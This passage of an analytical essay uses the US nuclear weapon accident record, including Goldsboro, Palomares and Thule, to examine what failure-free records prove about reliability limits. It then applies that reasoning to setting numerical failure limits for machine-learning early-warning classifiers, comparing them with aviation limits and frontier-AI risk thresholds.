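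Bishop describes a case from experiments on reactor-protection software. Two programs had faults in similar functions, but one fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other always produced a wrong 0. Only one of those answers could be wrong for any input, so the two faults never caused a failure together. Other pairs of faults in the same programs coincided far more often than they would by chance.

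This is a good reason to make safeguards different, but it doesn't establish how much credit to take for the difference. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also point out that a very different method may be a worse one, and that two programs, one written by each method, can then be less reliable than two written by the better method.

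Keeping teams apart also has disadvantages. Airbus used separately developed software in the flight controls of several airliners, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because doing so would have restricted the conversations in which engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that if two programs each have a failure probability of one in a thousand, nobody can infer from this alone that the probability of both failing together is one in a million. Someone must measure the pair, which for a claim of one in a million means 3 million tests without a joint failure, on inputs that match those the system will meet in use. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the very low failure rates demanded of life-critical systems, experiments cannot justify the assumption that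 programs fail independently.

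## Checking the claim against the accident record

Crashes and fires have tested all of a weapon's safeguards together, which tests of individual parts cannot do. The United States acknowledges 32 accidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Bombs fell from disintegrating aircraft or burned on runways, and in several cases their high explosive went off. Plummer and Greenwood point out that none of these accidents led to even a partial nuclear detonation.

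The official definition of an accident, which Donnell reprints, covers events such as the burning of a weapon, an explosion, contamination, loss or theft, and danger to the public. Lesser events were far more common. Pilkington (2013) reports in the *Guardian* that Schlosser found records of at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968, involving 1,250 weapons.

Any count of accidents includes only those that somebody noticed. Weaver describes a maintenance crew who went to check a faulty sensor in a missile silo in 2008 and found that an unnoticed fire had destroyed cables leading to the missile five days earlier.

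### Which accidents could have caused a detonation

Many of the early accidents could not have produced a nuclear yield, because the nuclear capsule was not in the bomb. A reader of *The final switch* (2013), a post by Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, compiled a list that includes 20 accidents up to June 1960. In 12 of them, the capsule was probably or certainly absent, or was travelling separately. In one of the 12, a bomber carrying two capsules and no bomb vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956.

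So a fault in the arming and firing system could have caused a detonation in at most 20 of the 32 accidents. These accidents are also old. According to the Pentagon's accident summaries, which the Center for Defense Information reprinted, most of the weapon systems involved have left service.

None of the 32 accidents involved a weapon designed to the 1968 limits. The enhanced electrical design entered the stockpile in 1977, and the only acknowledged accident since then involved an older missile warhead.

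### What a clean record can show

The zero-failure bound of about 3/*n* works well for long runs of tests. For a short run it's better to solve the equation exactly. If *n* accidents pass without a detonation, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of a detonation per accident is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 32 accidents this gives about 9 per cent, about 90,000 times one in a million. The table shows the same calculation for other ways of counting accidents. The "five serious accidents" are Goldsboro, Bunker Hill, Palomares, Thule and Damascus, all described below.

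| What is counted | Number with no detonation | 95 per cent upper limit | Multiple of the accident limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All acknowledged accidents | 32 | 9 per cent | 89,000 |
| Accidents in which the nuclear material may have been in place | 20 at most | 14 per cent | 140,000 |
| Five serious accidents | 5 | 45 per cent | 450,000 |
| Weapons in those five accidents | 16 | 17 per cent | 170,000 |
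| Weapons in Schlosser's 700 accidents and incidents | 1,250 | 0.24 per cent | 2,400 |
| Weapons designed to the 1968 limits | 0 | 100 per cent | 1,000,000 |

Walske's accident limit applies to each weapon in an accident, which is a reason to count weapons instead of crashes. But four bombs in one burning aircraft are not four independent trials, because the same cause could make them all fail. The fair figure for the serious accidents is therefore between 17 and 45 per cent.

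The limit of 0.24 per cent looks much better, but it covers a mixture of events, many of them minor. A weapon surviving a bump on a loading trolley is little evidence of how one would behave in a fire.

Another way to see how little the record can show is to assume a risk and ask how often it would produce 32 clean accidents. If the risk were 1 in 100 per accident, which is ten thousand times the limit, the chance of a clean record would be

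0.99³² ≈ 0.72

If each accident had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a detonation, all 32 would still pass without one about 72 times in 100. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, this would happen 97 times in 100. At 1 in 10, it would happen only about 3 times in 100, so the record seems to count against a risk that high. That evidence is weaker if only 20 accidents are relevant, because the figure then rises to 12 times in 100.

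Confirming the limit from the accident record alone would require three million accidents without a nuclear detonation. The United States had about one acknowledged accident a year in this period, and at that rate it would take about three million years to reach that number.

### How far the record should change someone's mind

Few people start with no opinion about whether weapons are safe. A Bayesian, meaning someone who expresses beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule, would ask how well each possibility predicted the evidence:

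new odds = old odds × P(clean record | limit met) / P(clean record | limit missed)

If the weapons meet the limit, a clean record is almost certain. If the true risk is 1 in 100, the chance of a clean record is 0.72, so a clean record raises the odds that the weapons meet the limit by a factor of only 1/0.72, or about 1.4. The table shows the result for three people with different starting beliefs. Each considers just two possibilities, that the risk is one in a million or that it is the higher figure at the top of the column.

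| Belief that the limit is met, before seeing the record | After, if the alternative is 1 in 10 | After, if the alternative is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 76 per cent | 13 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 97 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 99.6 per cent | 93 per cent |

The accident record should be fairly reassuring to a sceptic who feared a risk of 1 in 10, but it should hardly change the estimate of one who feared 1 in 100.

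In the last column, the person who began at 50 per cent still gives the dangerous possibility a 42 per cent chance. For that person, the probability that the next accident causes a detonation is about 0.42 × 0.01, or 1 in 240, about 4,200 times the limit. To justify a much lower figure, they would need other evidence, such as the argument from design or the details of what happened to the weapons.

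### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. It was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons, and both came loose. Five of the eight crew members survived.

One bomb went through almost the whole sequence that its designers had intended for an attack. A 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie, which Wellerstein quotes, gives the steps:

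1. A pin kept the bomb's internal power generator from starting. Someone had to pull it horizontally, which was meant to prevent accidents, but a lanyard let the crew do this from the cockpit. As the bomb bay twisted, it pulled the pin out.
2. The bomb fell and dragged out a cable, which started the generator.
3. Pressure switches responded to the altitude, the parachute opened and a timer ran.
4. The low-voltage and high-voltage batteries came on.
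5. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal.

The signal went no further because the ready/safe switch was still set to "safe". The crew had never sent the 28-volt signal that would have turned it.

The pressure switches and timer worked as designed, confirming that the bomb had left an aircraft and was falling. Donnell concludes that an accident may mimic the flight of a weapon in use. Several of the bomb's safeguards in effect checked for the same condition, so one event satisfied them all.

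The other bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb broke apart in waterlogged farmland. Its high-voltage battery never came on. Investigators found its ready/safe switch showing "armed", but according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), Sandia's investigators concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and damaged the contacts needed for a detonation.

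The Archive's first summary, which the website Free Government Information reposted, suggested that the second bomb could have detonated if the contacts had survived. The Archive revised its page two days after publication and now describes the bomb as not close to detonation.

Accounts also conflict over whether the second bomb's high explosive went off. Hansen, in *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, found a letter from the day of the accident that reported an explosion and another from two days later that withdrew the report. Brodie's review, written 26 years later, still describes an explosion, while the Pentagon's summary reports none. An explosion without a nuclear yield would have been a real test of one-point safety, so the number of such tests depends on which account is right.

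Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to this accident. Stevens writes that it was in the supply pipeline as a kit for the Air Force to install, and the Archive explains that the kit removed the lanyards. After the accident, the government took that type of bomb off alert until the bombs had the kit. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that safety changes reached the weapons promptly.

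### How close it came

In October 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, wrote the memorandum *Goldsboro Revisited, or How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb*. Jones corrected a popular account of the accident, which had overstated the bomb's yield, but agreed with its main point. Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the first bomb and wrote that the break-up and fall had defeated three, leaving only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" to prevent a catastrophe.

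Jones thought it credible that a short circuit could send power to the bomb's arming line as an aircraft broke apart, which could have caused a nuclear explosion. He concluded in the memorandum that the Mark 39 was not safe enough for airborne alert.

The type of switch that held had a poor record. Wellerstein describes an internal Sandia film in which an engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents" of ready/safe switches operating inadvertently. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* also refers to "many prearming incidents" with switches of this type. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a government meeting in 1963 that "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. He was referring to Goldsboro and to a crash in Texas, probably the one in 1958 in which a Mark 39's explosive detonated without a nuclear yield.

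Maggelet (2013), who has co-written a book on declassified accident reports, disagrees and answers the question of how close the bomb came with "Not at all". According to Maggelet, a crew had to carry out at least 19 steps to prearm and drop a bomb, and the aircraft had to supply a specific voltage and current for long enough to turn the switch; the bomb's own batteries could not turn it. Maggelet also lists two more safety switches between the first bomb's batteries and its firing circuit.

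The 19 steps are a poor measure of the danger because they describe how a crew would arm the bomb on purpose, and a short circuit need not involve all of them. Maggelet acknowledges about three dozen incidents in which faults or mistakes moved the switch to "ready" or "arm", though the firing circuit didn't charge in any of them.

The two extra switches are a better argument, because if they would have stayed open even with the ready/safe switch closed, closing that switch alone would not have detonated the bomb. But the National Security Archive reports that both of Sandia's 1961 investigations found that the bomb did not detonate because the arm/safe switch was on "safe" at release, and that it otherwise went through its normal arming sequence. Brodie and Jones, who also worked at Sandia, reached the same conclusion. The evidence favors the view that a single switch prevented detonation.

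The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that some accounts give four safety switches and others six. Nobody has published a measured probability that a break-up like this one would have closed the last switch, so "close" here means that few barriers remained and doesn't imply a high probability.

### Four later accidents

On 8 December 1964, at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana, the jet blast from one bomber helped push another off an icy taxiway. The second aircraft struck a concrete manhole box and caught fire, and parts of its five weapons burned. The designers had not anticipated this mixture of cold and heat, and the accident undermined the assumption that they could list the conditions a weapon would meet and deal with them one at a time.

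At Palomares in 1966, two of the four bombs hit the ground hard enough to detonate their high explosive. Neither gave a nuclear yield, which is evidence for one-point safety, but with only two trials the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of a yield in such a detonation is 78 per cent. The mistaken assumption was that an accident without a nuclear yield was a safe outcome. The explosions scattered plutonium, and about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation had to be shipped to the United States. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had warned in 1958 that a crash with sealed-pit weapons might scatter plutonium and require evacuations, but much of the official reassurance had been about nuclear detonation.

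The government continued airborne alert after Palomares, assuming that its military value justified the risk. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. The government ended the flights the next day, which removed a major source of severe accidents without any change to the weapons.

A mistake in routine maintenance could expose a warhead to an explosion even when the weapon was not flying on alert. In September 1980, a repairman in a Titan II missile silo at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell about seventy feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the fuel vapour exploded and threw the missile through the silo door. One person died, and searchers recovered the warhead intact.

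### What near misses add

Goldsboro and a harmless jettison at sea both add zero to a count of detonations. The details of Goldsboro are far more informative than the count, because they show which safeguards failed and whether they failed together.

Take an invented bomb with four safeguards that fail independently, each in 1 accident out of 32. All four fail together about once in a million accidents, so on paper the bomb meets the limit. Now take a second bomb with the same parts, but suppose that 1 accident in 20 is a fall that defeats three of the safeguards at once. The fourth still fails 1 time in 32, so the risk from such falls is

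1/20 × 1/32 = 1/640

The second bomb is about 1,600 times more dangerous than the limit allows. Yet it has a 95 per cent chance of going through 32 accidents without a detonation, so a clean record barely helps to tell it apart from the safe one.

An accident in which exactly three safeguards fail is much stronger evidence. Over 32 accidents, the first bomb has less than a 1 in 250 chance of producing at least one like this, while the second, dangerous bomb has about a 3 in 4 chance of producing one without any detonation. That result is therefore about 200 times as likely with the second bomb. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the second bomb is modelled on Goldsboro after the event. But even someone who initially gave the shared weakness only a 1 in 20 chance would then think it about ten times as likely as independence.

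Near misses outside accidents also help check the claim. In a break-up like Goldsboro's, the ready/safe switch had to provide nearly all the remaining protection, so it could fail in no more than about one in a million such break-ups to meet the limit. If 30 inadvertent operations occurred at a rate of one in a million, the switches must have had about 30 million opportunities to operate. That is 1,000 for every weapon in a stockpile of 30,000, even though many of the weapons did not have this kind of switch. A disintegrating aircraft is also surely a harsher test of the switch than an ordinary loading.

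The list of 32 accidents omits one of the most instructive failures. Stevens reports that in 1962, crews at an overseas base unloaded a package of four Mark 28 bombs from an aircraft on alert and found all four ready/safe switches in the armed position. An investigator took seven months to find the cause, a loose nut in a junction box that had connected an obsolete heating circuit to an arming line, bypassing the crew's control panel.

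One nut had armed four bombs, but the Defense Department did not class the event as an accident because nothing had burned, exploded or gone missing. A count of official accidents would therefore omit direct evidence of a common-cause failure in the kind of switch that had worked at Goldsboro a year earlier.

Recovery work can also produce near misses. In December 1964 a warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor of a Minuteman silo in South Dakota. The warhead survived the fall, but Sandia's staff worried that static electricity or careless handling during its removal could have had serious consequences.

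Near misses are also imperfect evidence because people report them unevenly. A base with thirty reports may be more dangerous than a base with none, or it may report more of its near misses. An engineer can learn how a safeguard fails from a single report, but to estimate how often it fails, the engineer also needs to know how many opportunities it had to fail.

### Good design or good luck

Officials often treated the absence of a detonation as evidence that the weapons were safe. In 1958, when sealed-pit weapons still had little track record, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an inadvertent detonation "approaches zero". In the mid-1970s, a formal review found that nobody could predict when weapons might detonate in some abnormal environments. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials reasoned that since no accidental detonation had occurred,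 they could commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually, which Sandia's experts found disturbing.

It is reasonable to argue that good design prevented nuclear explosions. Engineers provide several safeguards because they expect some to fail, and at Goldsboro the last one worked. An engineer in Sandia's film concedes that people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed. The early practice of keeping capsules apart from bombs also worked, and it accounts for a large share of the accidents that ended without a nuclear explosion. Luck had little to do with those outcomes, because a bomb without its capsule could not produce a nuclear explosion.

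Two former Secretaries of Defense, McNamara and William Perry, have credited luck for the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, according to Elise Rowan's chapter in Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015). Their claim is broader than one about accidents, because it also covers war and false warnings.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories of dangerous organisations. One holds that good design, backup safeguards and training can make them extremely reliable. The other holds that complex systems with closely linked parts will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that adding safeguards can create new ways to fail. Sagan found that the history of American nuclear weapons fitted the second theory better than he had expected. Schlosser's *Command and Control* reaches a similar view by describing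 the accidents themselves.

If the risk was 1 in 100 per accident, the most likely result was no detonation, so the word "luck" can mislead by suggesting that the good outcome was improbable. The government had still taken a roughly 1 in 4 chance of at least one accidental nuclear explosion. Weaver makes this point with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark about the *Challenger* space shuttle, that in Russian roulette it is little comfort that the first shot got off safely.

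For the sealed-pit weapons of the 1950s and 1960s, the argument for luck is stronger. It rests on the three defeated safeguards at Goldsboro, the repeated false operations of the fourth, and the later discovery that burning circuit boards could connect almost any circuit to any other. The number of detonations is consistent with either view. For weapons with the enhanced design, the accident record supports neither side, because none of them has been in an acknowledged accident. They may well be far safer, but the evidence for that comes from the physical argument and component tests.

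### Other nuclear states

No country is publicly known to have had an accidental nuclear detonation, but the public record outside the United States is thin. The Soviet Union lost submarines with nuclear weapons aboard, including K-219 in 1986 and *Komsomolets* in 1989, but left no public record comparable to the Pentagon's accident summaries. McNamara was guessing when he told the 1963 meeting that the Soviets were unlikely to be spending as much as the United States on preventing accidental launches.

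British weapons have come up in public discussion of a problem that American specialists called POPCORN, in which one weapon's accidental detonation might set off others stored nearby. The accident risks of weapons in the same store or aircraft would then not be independent. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. This was not a nuclear accident, but it shows that one nuclear-armed state can launch a missile at another by mistake.

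Combining all countries into one record would not help much, because their weapons differ and nobody knows how many accidents each country has had. Governments have strong reasons to hide accidents, so a country that discloses none may still have had one as serious as Goldsboro.

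## Writing a comparable requirement for a machine-learning system

A one-in-a-billion limit for a machine-learning system is meaningless until officials decide which event to forbid, what unit the probability applies to, which conditions to cover, and how much of the total risk the learned part may contribute. Weapon designers had an answer to each of these questions, but none of their answers applies directly to machine-learning systems.

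### Which event to forbid

A model error corresponds to a weapon's ready/safe switch moving when it shouldn't, which happened some thirty times without a nuclear explosion. The error is one component's wrong output, and it usually does no harm because something downstream ignores or corrects it. A detonation is a disaster whatever happens next, and four pounds of TNT is a clear threshold for one, so a rule forbidding model errors would not be comparable to a limit on detonations.

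People can also disagree about what counts as an error. If a classifier labels a satellite launch as a missile launch, it has correctly detected a large rocket but misclassified its purpose. For software that summarises intelligence reports, there may be no single right answer to compare with its output.

A warning system can also fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing an attack, and neither is harmless. By contrast, designers may let a weapon become inoperable in a fire, because an inoperable weapon is safe. A warning system that never raised an alarm would meet any limit on false alarms, but it would miss every attack.

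Any limit on false alarms needs a companion limit on missed attacks, because a classifier can be adjusted to give fewer false alarms by letting it miss more attacks. In an invented example, a classifier scores each sensor reading and raises an alarm above some cutoff. Harmless readings score 0 on average and real launches score 10, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With the cutoff at 6, the classifier gives a false alarm about once in a billion harmless readings and misses about 1 launch reading in 32,000. Raising the cutoff to 8.76 reduces false alarms to one in a billion billion, but the classifier then misses about 1 launch reading in 9.

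The closest counterpart of a premature detonation is a nuclear launch that leaders order because of a false warning. The Walske criteria don't cover such a launch. It results from the whole chain of sensors, software, officers and leaders, so the machine-learning component can contribute to it but can't cause it alone.

### Units, conditions and shares

Failing to specify the exposure unit caused confusion before 1968, and the unit is harder to choose for software than for a bomb. A warning classifier could have a limit per judgement, per year or per lifetime, but its lifetime is unclear if developers keep retraining it. If each year's version gets its own one-in-a-billion allowance, the total over thirty years is 3 in 100 million.

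The conditions under which a numerical limit applies matter at least as much as the number. For a weapon, the stockpile-to-target sequence describes them. A machine-learning system needs an operating profile, which describes the range and frequency of inputs it meets in real use. Some inputs will fall outside what its developers expected, such as a new type of missile, a failing sensor or deliberate jamming. An unexpected input caused a false alarm in September 1983, when Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles.

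If an official copies Walske and sets a separate limit for each abnormal episode, the total risk grows with the number of episodes. If the system meets 100 of them in its life, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one causes a false alarm is about 1 in 10,000. That is 100,000 times a one-in-a-billion allowance for ordinary conditions.

Finally, someone has to divide the total between the learned part and everything else. The 1957 limits for weapons depended on a guess about how much of the risk came from people, and a warning chain will probably need a similar guess.

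### A classifier that judges once a second

A plausible hypothetical example is a learned classifier that examines satellite data and decides, once a second for 30 years, whether a missile attack is under way. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. AI could change how these systems process, verify and present the information.

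Thirty years contain about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. If the chance of even one false alarm over that lifetime must not exceed one in a billion, the limit per judgement is about

10⁻⁹ / (9.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 10⁻¹⁸

At that rate, the classifier would raise one false alarm every 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Showing this by testing would take three billion billion judgements without a false alarm.

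Real false alarms would come in runs, but the division treats each second as an independent chance to fail. Glare on a cloud, for example, may fool the classifier for a quarter of an hour. If each run lasts 1,000 seconds, the same lifetime limit allows a false-alarm probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ per judgement, because a thousand wrong judgements count as one event.

The requirement changes far more if a false alarm has to get past other sensors and people before anything happens. Let *n* be the number of judgements and *p* the chance of a false alarm at each one. Let *s* be the chance that the other sensors fail to contradict a false alarm, and *h* the chance that people then order a launch. If *L* is the lifetime limit on launches caused by a false warning, the chain meets it when

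*n* × *p* × *s* × *h* ≤ *L*

Suppose the other sensors let through one in a thousand of the classifier's false alarms, and people act on one in a thousand of those. The classifier's limit could then be a million times higher, 10⁻¹² per judgement instead of 10⁻¹⁸.

One in a billion may not be the right value for *L*, either. Walske's group chose that figure because, multiplied by 10,000 weapons, it gave a national risk of 1 in 100,000. A country has only one warning chain, so the same reasoning would allow the chain a risk of 1 in 100,000. But a launch on a false warning could start a war, which would be much worse than a single accidental detonation. If the war would kill 100 million people and a detonation would kill 100,000, the limit should be a thousand times stricter, or 1 in 100 million.

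The table gives the highest false-alarm probability per judgement that each choice allows, ignoring runs.

| What a false alarm must get past | Lifetime limit 10⁻⁹ | Lifetime limit 10⁻⁸ | Lifetime limit 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Other sensors | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Other sensors and people | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁸ |

The loosest entry is ten billion times the strictest, though both apply to the same classifier. The classifier would almost certainly never raise a false alarm at 10⁻¹⁸, but it could raise about ten in 30 years at 10⁻⁸, which seems much more realistic for actual equipment.

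The looser entries depend on *s* and *h*, which are both conditional probabilities. *s* must be estimated from cases where the classifier has already made an error, and the same glare may cause an error in another sensor too. *h* is even harder to estimate, because leaders have so rarely faced a serious false warning that nobody can measure how often they would act on one.

### What governments have said about AI in nuclear command

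Governments have made commitments about *h* in words rather than numbers. In a 2022 working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warning systems, since a classifier informs a decision without making it.

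The three governments repeated the commitment in October 2025, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), but declined to support a new UN resolution on the subject. They objected that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the next review conference that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, again for both informing and executing the president's decisions.

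In November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed on something narrower when they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement doesn't restrict the systems used to warn a leader that an attack has begun.

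American law has a similar gap. Section 1638 of the FY2025 National Defense Authorization Act makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. It also lists early-warning networks among the places where AI could help.

A bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually supply some of the missing data. Testers would have to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", but the draft sets no numerical threshold.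 The Pentagon has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

The House passed its own version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's text, so the prohibition was not yet law.

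President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security is also qualitative. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it aims to field systems that are robust, steerable and controllable. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, calls the standard "precise" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The standard identifies what to test for, but two evaluators could apply it to the same classifier and disagree about whether it passes.

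None of these texts contains a failure probability. The public record shows no official numerical limit for machine learning in nuclear command, control or warning in any nuclear-armed state, though a classified one may exist. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which its staff reviewed in July 2026, there are no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to put human control into practice.

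In the formula, the commitments guarantee that *h* exists but don't limit its value. If officers accept every alarm that the other sensors confirm, *h* could be close to 1 even with a human fully in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) describes human control as a broad political principle that still has to be turned into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* likewise warns that governments are integrating AI before they have the safety frameworks to manage it.

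Agreement on a number would be harder still. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) attributes slow progress on standards partly to the lack of a shared understanding of the subject. Russia has opposed putting words such as "predictability" and "reliability" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them clearly. A limit that specifies the event and the unit of exposure would define at least one of these words.

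### The limit for aircraft

Civil aviation also has a one-in-a-billion limit, but for a different unit of exposure. For large airliners, European and American regulators expect each catastrophic failure condition, typically one that would destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause such a catastrophe.

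The regulators explain the figure in their guidance. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That suggested a limit of one in ten million flight hours for all systems together. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit. The choice of a hundred was arbitrary, but anyone can challenge it because they can see where it enters the calculation.

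The warning classifier runs for about 263,000 hours in 30 years, so a limit of one in a billion per hour would permit a total risk of about 1 in 3,800. This is some 260,000 times looser than a limit of one in a billion per lifetime. The hourly limit is equivalent to about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per judgement.

Aviation regulators set limits on the probability of failure for an aircraft's functions, but they don't ask for a failure probability for its software. Instead, they require more rigorous development and checking of software whose failure would do more harm. For the most critical software, developers must trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests exercise it thoroughly. This method works poorly for a neural network because no one can trace an individual trained parameter to a requirement.

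The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposes "learning assurance". Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and check how well the trained model performs on new data. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes starting with low-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Neither document relaxes the limit on catastrophic failures or sets a standard failure rate for the learned part. Regulators therefore still need an argument connecting the quality of the training process to the numerical failure limit for the aircraft.

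### Numerical thresholds for frontier AI

Researchers have also proposed numerical limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable risk. For example, it might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold specifies what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards.

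They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people ultimately care about, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

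Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, keep this structure but want developers to state the tolerable risk, preferably as a number. Developers would then translate it into measurable signs of danger and the safeguards that each sign requires. To estimate such risks, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide cyberattacks into steps and use expert judgement to assess how much AI helps with each. This method is close to the fault trees that Stevens distrusted, but with opinions in place of component data. It is probably more useful for comparing risks than for showing that one is below a limit.

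Developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical" and requires safeguards at each level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Neither framework sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more flexible. Developers who sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk based on a model's capabilities, and may add risk estimates. They must also consider the probability and severity of harm, but may express the result in words or as a score. Each developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies can accept different levels of risk and both comply.

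A threshold of this kind is easier to apply because it needs no exposure unit, but it leaves out how often people will use the capability and how often the safeguards will fail. Many of the harms also involve deliberate misuse, which the Walske criteria were not written to cover.

### Whether to set a number at all

The best reason to set a number is that it makes people state their assumptions. Two people can agree to require human control even though one expects officers to reject nearly every false alarm and the other expects them to accept most. The disagreement becomes obvious once both have to choose a value for *h*. As with weapons, a number can also guide design and give officials grounds to reject a system, even if nobody can confirm that a system meets it.

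The main objection is that a number may suggest knowledge nobody has. For the classifier, the most important inputs to the risk estimate are guesses about rare events and human behaviour in a crisis. An official who sees "10⁻⁹" in a safety report may approve a system they would have questioned if its developers had written "we think the officers would notice". A strict limit on false alarms can also lead developers to accept more missed attacks, or to neglect risks outside the limit, such as the system gradually making officers less inclined to check.

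These objections are stronger against a limit on the learned part alone than against one on the whole chain. A limit on the chain covers an outcome that people want to prevent, and it lets designers improve a sensor or slow down a procedure instead of making the classifier ten times more reliable. But a limit is easy to manipulate if the developer chooses the terms. The same classifier could fail a limit of 10⁻¹⁸ per judgement and pass one of 10⁻⁸, and which of these applies depends on the lifetime limit and how much credit the other safeguards receive. Officials should therefore fix the event, the unit, the conditions and the credit for other safeguards before any developer tells them what the system can achieve.

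## Testing a machine-learning system: how much is enough

Unlike weapons tests, software tests destroy nothing, so a developer can run a warning classifier on three million recorded sensor readings in an afternoon. If the tests are independent and none fails, the zero-failure bound of about 3/*n* for *n* tests gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is no more than about one in a million.

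Software can have a failure probability even though most programs always give the same answer to the same input. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli explain that the randomness comes from the inputs, which arrive unpredictably from the outside world, and the program gets some of them wrong. A failure probability therefore describes a program together with its operating profile, so a program that is reliable in one place can be unreliable elsewhere.

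### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli worked at NASA and had aircraft mainly in mind, though they list the arming of nuclear warheads among the uses that worried them. They consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If it just meets that requirement, it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. The zero-failure bound requires three times as much testing, with no failures.

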